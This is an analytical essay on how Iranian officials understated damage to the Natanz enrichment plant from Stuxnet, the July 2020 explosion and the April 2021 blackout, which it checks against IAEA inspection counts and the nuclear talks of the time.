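# How Iran minimized the damage from Stuxnet and the Natanz sabotage during nuclear negotiations

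## Natanz, its inspectors and the nuclear talks

The Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz, in central Iran, is a large underground facility where Iran has enriched much of its uranium. Saboteurs damaged the Natanz site three times between 2009 and 2021. The Stuxnet malware wrecked centrifuges in the underground halls in 2009 and 2010. On 2 July 2020 an explosion hit a building where Iran produced advanced centrifuges. On 11 April 2021 sabotage knocked out the underground plant's power supply.

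After each incident, Iranian officials at first described less damage than later evidence showed. Twice they did so close to talks with foreign governments about the nuclear program. Bargaining, domestic politics, deterrence or ignorance of what had broken could explain the pattern. Choosing among these explanations requires some knowledge of how the plant works, what outsiders could check, and who was talking to whom at the time.

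### Centrifuges, cascades and time

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few percent for reactor fuel and to about 90 percent for weapons. A centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, and the machine draws off the gas nearer the middle, which is slightly richer in uranium-235.

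No existing centrifuge can enrich natural uranium to the level of reactor fuel in a single pass, and each one handles very little gas, according to Barzashka and Oelrich's *Enrichment Cascades*. Engineers therefore link many machines into a cascade. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, in Physics Today, explains that connecting them in series raises the enrichment level and connecting them in parallel raises the flow. At Natanz in 2009, a cascade consisted of 164 IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuges.

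Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If none of those are lost along the way, the plant must remove 800 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.5 percent, or seven in 200. It must remove another 165 to reach 20 percent, but only about 27 more to reach 90 percent. Counting atoms is a crude measure of effort, but the proper measure gives a similar result. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, estimates that enrichment to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material.

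Diplomats care how many centrifuges are running because the number affects breakout time, the usual measure of how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Nearly 6,000 early-generation centrifuges could turn natural uranium into about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium within a year, according to NTI's *Nuclear 101*. Half as many would need about twice as long. Breakout time also depends on the starting material, and a stockpile already enriched to 3.5 percent shortens it considerably.

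The 2015 nuclear agreement, the JCPOA, set limits based on this calculation. In exchange for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to enrich uranium at Natanz with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and to limit its enrichment level and stockpile. Breakout time was a year or more when the deal took effect in 2016, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began to breach its limits in 2019, and by early 2021 the estimate had fallen to two or three months. NTI cautions that a government determined to build a bomb would probably not plan around such calculations. Negotiators did use them, though, and a side that misjudged the number of working centrifuges would also be wrong about how much time it had.

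Iran's enrichment capacity depends on how many of its installed centrifuges are working. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) records that the Fuel Enrichment Plant had 8,610 centrifuges installed at the end of January 2010, but only 3,772 were receiving gas. Quoting the installed total as Iran's capacity would have more than doubled the true figure. Capacity also depends on the centrifuge model. Iranian officials claimed in April 2021 that their newest machine, the IR-9, was 50 times as efficient as the IR-1. Damage to a workshop that builds advanced centrifuges can therefore deprive a program of years of future capacity, even if every machine in the enrichment halls keeps running.

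### What inspectors could count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the main outside source on what was running at Natanz. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, its inspectors check that nobody diverts declared nuclear material to weapons. During the Stuxnet period, they had cameras and seals on the installed cascades and on the stations where gas enters and leaves. They took a full inventory of the plant's uranium once a year. They also made 35 unannounced inspections between March 2007 and February 2010, about one a month.

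The Director General reported the results to the IAEA's governing board roughly every quarter, with reports in November 2009 and in February, May, September and November 2010. Each report gave the number of cascades installed, the number receiving gas on a stated day, and the kilograms of uranium that had gone in and come out.

These figures are good, but they have two weaknesses as evidence of what an attack did. First, they are snapshots. The November 2010 report, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), lists 29 cascades receiving gas on 5 November and none on 16 November. On 22 November Iran told the agency that 28 were running again. A footnote to the 5 November count adds that some of the 4,816 machines in those 29 cascades may have been getting no gas.

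The other weakness is that the reports seldom give a cause. In January 2010 inspectors found that Iran had disconnected a number of centrifuges in 11 cascades of one unit, but the agency recorded this without explaining it. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, could not determine from the inspection data whether Stuxnet had caused the November halt or destroyed any equipment.

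Part of the trouble was that the inspectors' job was to track uranium. The enrichment chapters of both 2010 reports list machines, cascades and gas, but not the computers and electrical equipment that controlled the machines, where Stuxnet operated. Inspectors also could not see the centrifuge workshops, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, and its earlier voluntary measures on centrifuge manufacturing had lapsed in 2004. When inspectors saw a machine leave the hall, they therefore had no way to count the spares available to replace it.

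The JCPOA expanded inspectors' access. From January 2016 they could enter the enrichment plants daily on request and monitor the production of rotor tubes and bellows, the main spinning parts of a centrifuge. They still had this access when the Natanz building exploded in July 2020.

Inspectors' access shrank again on 23 February 2021, less than seven weeks before the blackout. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that inspectors still visited the enrichment halls regularly and could count the cascades there, but lost daily access on request. Their cameras kept recording in the workshops and stores, but Iran withheld the recordings. Iran also stopped declaring how many rotor tubes and bellows it made. The agency could no longer establish whether Iran had built new IR-1s to replace broken machines. After the blackout, the number of replacements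 was the most important figure because it affected how fast the plant could recover.

Iran made these cuts under a law that its parliament had already passed, so it cannot have meant them to hide damage from an attack that had not happened yet. They hid some of it all the same. (The much wider loss of inspections that began in 2025 is a separate matter.)

Reporting was also slow. The IAEA issued 12 short updates between its quarterly reports of February and May 2021, several within days of the blackout. The agency's list shows that they covered new cascades, new enrichment levels and the storage of camera data. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) describes the quarterly report of 31 May as the first update on the state of the enrichment program since the attack. An official who described the damage on 11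 April could therefore expect about seven weeks to pass before the inspectors published a full count.

### Where the talks stood

Iran played down all three attacks, but the phrase "during negotiations" fits only 2021 fairly well. It is loose for 2010, and it is wrong for 2020 if it means talks between Iran and the United States.

Stuxnet did its known damage during a long gap between meetings. Iran met the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in Geneva on 6 and 7 December 2010, 14 months after the previous attempt at talks, according to DW's *Slow progress* (2010). President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad first conceded on 29 November, a week before the Geneva meeting, that a virus had affected centrifuges, as Crail reported in *Major Powers to Hold More Talks With Iran*.

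The Geneva meeting produced little beyond an agreement to meet again, and the second meeting, in Istanbul on 21 and 22 January 2011, collapsed. Iran wanted the other side to lift sanctions and accept its enrichment program before any further discussion of its nuclear activities, according to The Moscow Times' *Failed Iran Nuclear Talks* (2011). The two sides never got as far as negotiating centrifuge numbers, though secrecy about how many machines were broken might still have affected how confident each side felt.

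Iran and the United States were not holding nuclear talks in July 2020. President Hassan Rouhani had said on 24 June that Iran would talk to Washington once the United States announced its return to the JCPOA, while the Trump administration was trying to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran. The Arms Control Association reported that month that Iran had triggered the JCPOA's dispute mechanism against Britain, France and Germany on 3 July, the day after the Natanz explosion, complaining that they had failed to deliver the trade it had been promised. The dispute was a kind of bargaining over whether the deal would survive, and the strength of Iran's centrifuge workshops affected it only indirectly.

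The main case is the Vienna talks of 2021, which the European Union convened to bring the United States and Iran back into the agreement. The two would not meet face to face, so diplomats from the other parties went between them. According to USIP, the first round ran from 6 to 9 April and the second from 15 to 20 April. The blackout on 11 April fell between the rounds, one day after Iran had celebrated its National Nuclear Day by showing off new centrifuges, including a cascade of 164 advanced IR-6s at Natanz.

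The plant's capacity was on the agenda in Vienna, unlike in Istanbul. One working group was already discussing which nuclear steps Iran would have to take, and another which sanctions the United States would have to lift. Iran told the IAEA on 13 April that it would enrich to 60 percent, and began on 17 April, during the second round of talks. The Arms Control Association could not tell how breakout time would change overall, because the lost centrifuges would lengthen it and a stock of 60 percent material would shorten it. Foreign governments had to negotiate despite that uncertainty, and Iran presumably knew more than they did.

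### What counts as minimizing

Here, minimizing means publicly describing damage as smaller than the evidence shows, whether or not the speaker knew better. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), which runs the nuclear program, did this on 23 November 2010, when he said Iran had caught the virus as it was trying to enter and had kept it from harming equipment. Six days later Ahmadinejad spoke of problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

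Ahmadinejad's own phrase is harder to judge because it contains no figure, so almost no loss could prove it false. It still minimized the damage if the loss was so large that the phrase would have misled an ordinary listener.

Silence, unlike a public statement, can't be checked against the evidence. Inspectors saw the disconnected centrifuges in January 2010, and Iranian officials first acknowledged Stuxnet's presence in the country that September. Between those dates, the officials may have been hiding something, or they may not have known what was wrong with their machines.

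Officials can deny an attack without disputing the size of the damage. Salehi reportedly also denied an attack on 23 November, when he rejected reports linking that month's halt in enrichment to Stuxnet. This account is weakly sourced, since it comes from the blog djtechnocrat (2010), which got it second-hand from a report by the Iranian agency ISNA. The denial may also have been true. Crail, writing after the Geneva meeting, thought it unclear whether the worm had caused the halt.

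Iran also admitted damage while withholding the cause. Four days after the 2020 explosion, the AEOI's spokesman confirmed that the building had produced advanced centrifuges and acknowledged that the incident could slow their development. On 10 July, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman still said it was too early to confirm the cause publicly.

An official can minimize damage through honest error, by understating it while believing what he says. Inspection records contain corrections that look innocent. In 2010, Iran revised its estimate of how much uranium was lodged inside equipment at the Natanz plant, and the IAEA, using the new figure, found the plant's accounts within normal measurement uncertainty. An official who announces on the morning of a power cut that the centrifuges are fine, before anyone has tested them, may be making the same kind of mistake. Comparing his statement with the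 damage is enough to show that it was minimizing, but calling it a lie requires separate evidence of what he knew when he spoke.

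## Stuxnet's centrifuge losses and Iran's account of them

Neither Salehi nor Ahmadinejad said how many centrifuges Stuxnet had damaged, so outsiders had to estimate the number from the malware and the IAEA's record of which cascades were running. Engineers began analyzing the malware after a Belarusian security firm found it in June 2010. Its code is good evidence of what the attackers wanted to do at Natanz, and the IAEA's record is good evidence of which cascades stopped, but no public evidence links any particular broken centrifuge to the code.

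### How Stuxnet changed rotor speeds

A frequency converter, a kind of programmable power supply, sets the speed of each centrifuge's motor. The converters take commands from industrial controllers, and Stuxnet infected controllers made by the German company Siemens. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggested that staff had unknowingly carried the malware in on a removable drive.

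In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical study of the code, Langner (2013) found two attacks. The older one, in a version submitted to a virus-scanning website in 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. In 2009 the attackers switched to changing the rotors' speed. The new code ran the rotors at 84,600 revolutions per minute, a third above their normal 63,000, for 15 minutes. About a month later, it took 50 minutes to slow them almost to a standstill and bring them back up to speed. Then the cycle repeated.

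Spinning too fast strains the rotor wall. At 84,600 revolutions per minute, the wall of an IR-1 moves at 443 meters per second, and Albright and colleagues put the limit of its aluminum tube at about 440 to 450 meters per second. Slowing down is also dangerous because the IR-1 normally runs faster than several of its resonant speeds, and the vibration can break it each time it passes through one.

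The attack probably didn't destroy every machine it reached. The converters sped up the rotors so gradually that they would have reached only about 79,000 to 83,000 revolutions per minute after 15 minutes. Albright and colleagues thought even this speed might break the rotors, while Langner doubted the first run would have destroyed all the machines, since the attackers had also written a second routine.

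Stuxnet's older pressure attack recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, but the speed attack was cruder and suspended the controller's normal program while it ran. Many accounts, including *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), say that operators watched recordings of normal readings while their centrifuges shook apart. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. During the speed attack, any monitoring screen that took its readings from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last speed stored there, which would have looked right because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation. The code also switched off the converters' warnings. Langner thought that staff could still have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

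Centrifuges at Natanz regularly broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that as many as 10 percent of IR-1s could fail in a year. Iran had designed the plant to keep running through such failures. When a machine began to vibrate, valves isolated it from the rest of the cascade, and engineers replaced it while the other machines kept running. The control-room screens showed an isolated machine as a grey dot, and two such dots are visible in an official photograph of Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. An attack that broke some rotors every few weeks would have looked like a bad run of ordinary failures. Langner believed the attackers intended this, because the sudden loss of hundreds of centrifuges would have led Iran's engineers to look for a cause.

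### Counting the missing machines

On 2 November 2009, according to the IAEA (2009), 3,936 centrifuges at the Fuel Enrichment Plant were receiving gas and Iran had installed another 4,756. That makes 8,692, the highest total up to then. They stood in three modules, A24, A26 and A28, each with room for 18 cascades. Most of the trouble was in A26. Albright and colleagues compiled the state of its cascades from successive IAEA reports:

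| Date | Receiving gas | Under vacuum, without gas | Disconnected or not under vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Centrifuges under vacuum usually spin even when they receive no gas, so Stuxnet could have damaged them too. Between November and the end of January, 11 of the 18 cascades stopped being under vacuum.

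Eleven full cascades hold 1,804 centrifuges, but that number is an upper limit because the IAEA referred only to "a number of centrifuges" in them. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000, and inferred from the replacement that the machines had broken. The inspectors' published reports don't give a count. The estimate is close to six full cascades, or 984 machines, which is about 11 percent of the 8,692 installed.

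An article from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the same loss sound larger by describing about 980 centrifuges as one-fifth of the plant. That share fits the 4,920 machines that were enriching in mid-2009, according to Albright and Shire (2009) in *IAEA Report on Iran*, but not the larger number installed. Both totals are valid bases for comparison, but the smaller one can mislead because most of the cascades that Iran took apart that winter were already running without gas. The number of centrifuges receiving gas fell only from 3,936 to 3,772 between November and January, a loss of one cascade.

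The damage barely showed in the plant's overall total, which fell from 8,692 centrifuges to 8,610, a drop of 82, or less than 1 percent. The lower figure adds up only if the inspectors counted every cascade in A26 as full, including the 11 with disconnected machines. The 82 correspond to half a cascade in A28, where Iran had emptied one cascade and was emptying another. Stuxnet can't easily explain those removals, since the centrifuges in A28 were not under vacuum and presumably not spinning. Iran may have been taking them as spares.

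A loss of 1,000 centrifuges over 12 months would hardly have stood out, since a plant of this size would lose about 870 a year at a failure rate of 10 percent. Over three months, the same rate gives about 215. The case for something abnormal therefore depends on how quickly the machines failed and how many of them were in one module.

Iran seems to have been slow to fill all the empty places in its cascades. In September 2010 the IAEA listed 54 installed cascades of 164 machines each, which would be 8,856 machines, more than before the losses. The IAEA's November report gave an actual count of 8,426. Iran had by then enlarged six cascades to 174 machines, so 54 full cascades would have held 8,916. The plant was 490 machines short, about three cascades' worth, so the cascades listed as installed were clearly not all complete. The figures match exactly if all the empty places were in cascades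 that were not enriching. The agency gave no reason for the shortfall, so Stuxnet may not have caused it.

### Why the link to Stuxnet is an inference

The code fits the IR-1 closely. After slowing the rotors, it returns them to 1,064 turns a second. In mid-2008, before the malware is thought to have reached Iran, an official from a government that tracked Iran's program told Albright's institute that this was the IR-1's nominal speed. The top speed in the code is almost exactly the speed at which an IR-1 rotor should burst. Most of the infected computers were in Iran.

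All this identifies the target, but not how many machines the attackers hit. Langner, who had no doubt that Natanz was the target, wrote that no outsider knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected there, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of frequency converter, one Iranian and one Finnish, that the code checks for before it attacks. The IAEA didn't know either. Iran had not declared its converters, and it had never let inspectors look closely enough at the control equipment to identify the controllers.

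Module A24 is hard to reconcile with the Stuxnet explanation. It held the same model of centrifuge as A26, yet 17 or 18 of its 18 cascades were enriching at every count from August 2009 to August 2010. Albright and colleagues suggested, without evidence for either possibility, that A24's controls may have used different converters, which would have kept the attack from starting, or that Iran may have replaced broken machines too quickly for the inspectors' counts to show the losses.

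The main rival explanation is a bad batch of centrifuges. If Iran had made or assembled the machines in A26 poorly, they might have failed in large numbers without any sabotage. Albright and colleagues found it odd that Iran's second module would be worse than its first, and odder that faulty machines would have run for so long before failing. The second objection is weakened by the fact that the number of cascades enriching in A26 had been falling since the summer of 2009, months before the mass disconnections. One would expect such a slow decline from either poor machines or malware that struck once a month.

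Stuxnet remains the likelier cause of a large part of the loss. The best single reason to think so is Ahmadinejad's admission that hostile software had affected centrifuges, but he gave no number. The estimate of 1,000 centrifuges comes from people who inferred that Stuxnet was the cause.

### How much it set Iran back

The plant's output rose while centrifuges were failing. Inspectors verified that it had produced 1,808 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride by 22 November 2009 and 3,135 kilograms by 17 October 2010, an average of about 123 kilograms a month between those dates. For the year before, the totals in Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran*, an extract from the agency's November 2009 report, imply about 80 kilograms a month. Monthly production rose by about half, although fewer machines were receiving gas for most of the period than in mid-2009.

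In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) based her argument on this growth. She called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. As quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she acknowledged that output might have grown faster without the attack but found it "evident that there was no setback during that period". She thought Iran might have benefited, partly because the world overestimated the damage.

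Her argument works well against the boldest claims, such as the security company Kaspersky Lab's suggestion that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more. It is weaker against the claim that about 1,000 centrifuges broke, because a plant can lose machines and still produce more with the rest. Albright and colleagues thought that the operators had replaced broken machines first in the cascades that were enriching. They also pointed out that output was still far below what the IR-1 was designed to achieve.

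Iran's gas use is weak evidence of damage. After January 2010 Iran used more gas for each kilogram of product, which could mean its centrifuges were enriching badly. The IAEA's totals show a rise from 9.8 kilograms of gas per kilogram of product that winter to 10.4 between late January and mid-October. But the plant had used more than 11 in the year before the mass disconnections, so by this measure it was running better in 2010 than in 2009.

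The number of cascades in operation allows a rough estimate of the production Iran might have lost. In June 2009, 30 cascades were enriching. From January to August 2010, inspectors counted 23 or 24. If the missing cascades had kept running as well as the others, the plant would have made up to 30 percent more, or about 400 kilograms over 11 months. That is a little over three months' production at the actual rate. The estimate is too high if something other than Stuxnet caused part of the decline, and too low if the attack also kept Iran from starting up A28, whose cascades stood idle throughout those months. Still, it suggests a delay of months, as does the later estimate reported in the Cato Institute article.

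Albright's institute and Barzashka agree that Stuxnet did not delay the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. They disagree over whether Natanz would otherwise have expanded faster, which inspection reports cannot settle. In another report in February 2011, which the Iran Times quoted at length, the institute called the effect of the attack "significant" and said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion. But it also said that the attack did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium.

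According to the February report, Iran probably limited further damage by shutting down many cascades for months. Some of the cascades idle in 2010 may therefore have been intact but switched off as a precaution. Iran lost their production while they were idle, but could restart them without building anything. By November 2011, according to the IAEA (2011), Iran declared that 37 of its 54 cascades were receiving gas, compared with 23 in August 2010.

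Later scholars have mostly debated Stuxnet's significance rather than the damage it caused. Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), accepted that the worm had disrupted enrichment but used the case to argue that cyberattacks add only marginally to the power of strong states over weak ones. Aanonsen studied how experts and officials came to see such attacks as a useful policy tool. She cites Albright and colleagues for an estimate of more than 1,000 destroyed centrifuges, but her table of cyberattacks lists "1,000 centrifuges destroyed" without qualification. The 2010 report had given the number in a title that ended with a question mark, and was labeled a "Preliminary Assessment". Later repetition of the figure has added no new evidence for it.

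### What Iran claimed

In their first statements about Stuxnet, in the autumn of 2010, Iranian officials acknowledged that it had infected the personal computers of workers at Bushehr, Iran's first nuclear power plant. Zetter (2010) reported in *Iran*, an article for Wired, that they insisted the worm had not reached the nuclear program's working systems or harmed the program, and that they did not mention whether it had infected computers at Natanz. CBS News' *Iran Confirms Stuxnet Worm Halted Centrifuges* adds that in October Salehi blamed a small leak, not the worm, for a delay of several months in starting up Bushehr.

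The claim about Bushehr is defensible. The IAEA confirmed on 27 October that Iran had begun loading fuel into the reactor, which would be unlikely if the plant were crippled. Ahmadinejad's later account contradicted the wider claim that the nuclear program was unharmed.

Salehi conceded more on 23 November, saying that Westerners had sent a virus to Iran's "nuclear sites", in the plural, "one year and several months ago". That would be mid-2009, when the number of cascades enriching in A26 was starting to fall. His date fits the damage, although he claimed in the same statement that Iran had stopped the virus before it did any.

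On the same day, the IAEA reported that enrichment had halted completely a week earlier. Salehi reportedly denied that Stuxnet had caused the halt, which is one of his more defensible statements. By Iran's count, nearly all the cascades were running again within a week, so large-scale destruction that month is unlikely. Albright and colleagues wondered whether Iran had shut the plant down to remove the malware.

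Six days later Ahmadinejad contradicted his nuclear chief by admitting to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. He blamed software that the attackers "had installed in electronic parts". He added that the problems were over and that the attackers would not be able to do it again. His admission is stronger evidence against Salehi's account than anything in the inspection record, because it doesn't depend on inferring what broke the machines in A26.

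Ahmadinejad was probably referring to Stuxnet, since he spoke of malicious software after months of speculation about the worm and repeated Salehi's claim that Iranian specialists had stopped it. If he meant an earlier operation, Salehi could still have been telling the truth about Stuxnet. In January 2010 the New York Times had reported that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges. Ahmadinejad's phrase "installed in electronic parts" fits that sabotage better than it fits a worm that spread on USB drives.

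Ahmadinejad was speaking of Iran's centrifuges as a whole when he said "a limited number", and 11 percent of those installed is a limited share. The institute itself wrote in February 2011 of "relatively limited damage". Ahmadinejad could also have cited the rise in output. The phrase would have been absurd if he had been describing only module A26, where Iran had disconnected machines in 11 of 18 cascades.

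The word "problems" is harder to defend. If Albright and colleagues were right, around 1,000 centrifuges had broken so badly that Iran had to replace them, which listeners would be unlikely to guess from hearing of problems with a limited number of machines. It is also unclear whether the problems were over. Three weeks before he spoke, the plant was still 490 machines short of full cascades, and in August a third of the cascades in A26 had still not returned to vacuum. His statement was accurate about the cause, as far as anyone can tell, and defensible about the share of the plant affected. But it understated how badly the machines were damaged, though he minimized the damage much less than Salehi had six days earlier.

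## First statements and corrections after the 2020 explosion and the 2021 blackout

After inspectors first saw disconnected centrifuges at Natanz, Iran took about ten months to admit that malware had damaged machines there. It admitted damage much sooner after the two later attacks, conceding serious damage three days after the explosion of July 2020 and some damage one day after the blackout of April 2021. Both attacks were hard to hide, because satellites can photograph the ruins of an explosion and a blackout can stop thousands of centrifuges at once, but the first official account of each was still wrong.

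### The assembly hall, July 2020

The explosion happened on 2 July 2020. Early accounts from Iran described a "limited" fire in a "shed under construction" (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, 2020). Officials also called the building an "industrial shed" (DW, *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility damaged in fire*, 2020). Neither phrase indicated that Iran had lost the hall where it assembled its advanced centrifuges.

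Workers in the main hall built rotor assemblies, the fast-spinning core of each centrifuge, and Iran intended an annex for motors and other electrical parts. Construction began in 2013 and the center opened in 2018, so "under construction" was two years out of date. "Shed" was defensible, because an assembly hall is a large industrial shed, but it didn't describe what was inside. Officials were right that the fire was confined to one building. The Arms Control Association reported that the explosion did not affect the site's uranium enrichment area, and that the IAEA said on 3 July its inspections would continue.

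Iran corrected its account on Sunday 5 July, according to DW, though the Arms Control Association dates the news conference to 6 July. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the AEOI's spokesman, said the incident had caused "significant damage" and could slow the development and production of advanced centrifuges "in the medium term". *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, 2020) reported him as saying that the building had held advanced equipment and precision measuring devices that were now "either destroyed or damaged". He did not quantify the damage or define "medium term".

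Three days later, Albright and colleagues published their analysis of satellite images taken on 4 and 5 July. They judged the damage to the main hall extensive and "likely irreparable". Zetter, in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, later put the destroyed share of the plant at about three-fourths. Kamalvandi's word "significant" understated the damage, but he had also said that Iran would replace the building with a bigger one, which more or less conceded that it was past repair. His second account was incomplete but not badly misleading.

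Fassihi and colleagues reported a setback of months to the nuclear program, while the Arms Control Association cited estimates of up to two years for the production of advanced centrifuges. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The IR-1s underground kept running, so the program as a whole lost little at first, but Iran could not easily mass-produce the machines meant to replace them. Kamalvandi added that the hall had been working below full capacity because of the JCPOA's limits. If so, Iran lost less current production than the extent of the damage suggests.

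Later evidence is mixed. By April 2021 Iran was rebuilding the facility deep inside a nearby mountain, according to Associated Press' *Iran blames Israel for sabotage at Natanz nuclear site* (2021). In June, eleven months after the explosion, the Institute for Science and International Security still described the new assembly plant as under construction. Meanwhile, Iran kept installing advanced centrifuges in the underground plant, including the first cascade of IR-2ms in October 2020. By 3 April 2021, 870 advanced machines were enriching uranium there, according to the IAEA.

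That number doesn't prove that the explosion did little harm. The IAEA noted in February that Iran had moved at least one of the five cascades from the pilot plant, a smaller enrichment plant on the same site. The inspectors' reports don't show how many of the other centrifuges Iran assembled after the explosion, or how many more it would have had if the hall had stayed intact.

Iran admitted the damage before it named the cause. By 5 July, a Middle Eastern intelligence officer and a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guard had both said a bomb was responsible, according to Fassihi and colleagues. Satellite images were consistent with this, and Albright and colleagues saw signs of one large detonation, possibly with a crater, at the northwest corner of the building. On 7 July Nour News, an outlet with ties to Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called the explosion "a deliberate attack".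 Three days later, the Foreign Ministry still declined to confirm a cause. The authorities eventually described the explosion as sabotage, and by the following April the Associated Press mentioned this finding as established.

### Three days in April 2021

On the day of the 2021 blackout, Iran called it an attack but denied any damage, which it admitted only later. Kamalvandi said on Sunday 11 April that the entire complex had lost power but that there were no casualties or damage. *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage* (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021) reports that his chief, Salehi, called the outage "nuclear terrorism" the same day. The Iran Times (2021) later pointed out that the first announcement referred only to a "blackout", with no mention of an explosion, and specifically denied that any centrifuges had been damaged.

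The plant had an emergency power supply to keep the centrifuges spinning when outside power failed, so a blackout alone would not necessarily have broken them. The first announcement might have been accurate if the emergency supply had worked, but the attack disabled that too. Fereydoun Abbasi, a former head of the AEOI who chaired parliament's energy committee, said the explosion had damaged both the power distribution system and the cable from the emergency batteries to the centrifuges, according to Iran International's *Was A Bomb The Weapon Used To Sabotage Iran Nuclear Site?*.

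Operators have to slow an IR-1 in stages to limit the same vibration that made Stuxnet's slowdowns dangerous, and they can't do this without power. David Albright told Zetter that the rotor may then scrape the casing, a few millimeters away, and burst. The uranium gas inside can also solidify. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA's safeguards division, added that fragments and metal dust can get into the pipes linking the cascade and wreck other machines, so technicians may have to replace the piping as well. They can't see any of this damage until they take off the outer casings, so the first denial may have been a guess.

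Iran changed its first account of the 2021 blackout after a day. On 12 April Saeed Khatibzadeh, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, acknowledged that the attack had damaged IR-1 centrifuges but didn't say how many, the Associated Press reported. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif sent the UN Secretary-General a letter, which The Iran Primer (2021) published in full, about "the disruption of the operations" at the plant and promised to replace "all the damaged centrifuges". Salehi said that only IR-1s had been damaged and that enrichment at Natanz had not stopped. Kamalvandi now described a "small explosion" and said Iran could repair the damage quickly.

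Kamalvandi was speaking from a hospital bed. He had fallen about 20 feet down a hole while visiting the site after the attack, breaking an ankle and gashing his head. Heinonen, who knew how carefully nuclear plants cover such openings, took the accident as a sign that parts of the building were badly damaged. This is weak evidence, because the hole may have been there before the explosion.

The same Monday, Alireza Zakani, a hardline politician who ran parliament's research center and had political reasons to stress the failure, gave the largest estimate of any Iranian official. "Several thousand centrifuges were damaged and destroyed," he said on television, according to the Iran Times, which found no other Iranian figure for the losses. He also said that "most" of Iran's enrichment infrastructure was gone, according to Iran International, and that saboteurs had hidden 150 kilograms of explosive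 in equipment sent abroad for repair.

On 13 April the government's spokesman, Ali Rabiei, moved back toward the first account, denying reports that the attack had affected enrichment capacity and saying Iran would soon repair the damage. The Foreign Ministry had admitted the day before that centrifuges were broken, so he can't have been repeating an early guess.

Unnamed Israeli and American intelligence officials gave a much longer estimate, telling Fassihi and colleagues that the explosion had destroyed the internal power system and that Iran could need at least nine months to restore production to its earlier level. Israel was the suspected attacker, so its officials had an interest in making the attack look effective. Heinonen doubted that replacing a transformer and some centrifuges would take nine months, but he thought rebuilding whole cascades might be slow. He told Zetter that Iran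 could recover in about six months by abandoning the wrecked cascades and installing 1,500 IR-2ms in an empty part of the hall.

### What the inspectors counted

The inspectors' figures are good enough to test most of these claims, though none of the figures dates from the days when officials made the claims. The IAEA's reports give the number of cascades receiving gas at the Fuel Enrichment Plant on four dates in 2021. The IR-4 is another advanced centrifuge model.

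| Date | IR-1 cascades | IR-2m cascades | IR-4 cascades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 30 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 3 April | 30 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| 24 May | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 25 August | 29 | 5 | 2 | 36 |

Eight days before the attack, 5,060 IR-1s and 870 advanced machines were enriching uranium. Six weeks after it, 15 of the 30 IR-1 cascades, with about 2,530 centrifuges, were getting no gas. At least one IR-2m cascade of 174 machines had also stopped, bringing the total number of idle centrifuges to roughly 2,700.

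This comparison contradicts Rabiei's denial unless "capacity" means the number of installed cascades, which did not fall. On 21 April, ten days after the attack, the IAEA counted 38 installed cascades, including all 30 IR-1 cascades, but said only that "a number were being used". News coverage that day reported growth, although *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021) noted that the number of damaged centrifuges was unknown.

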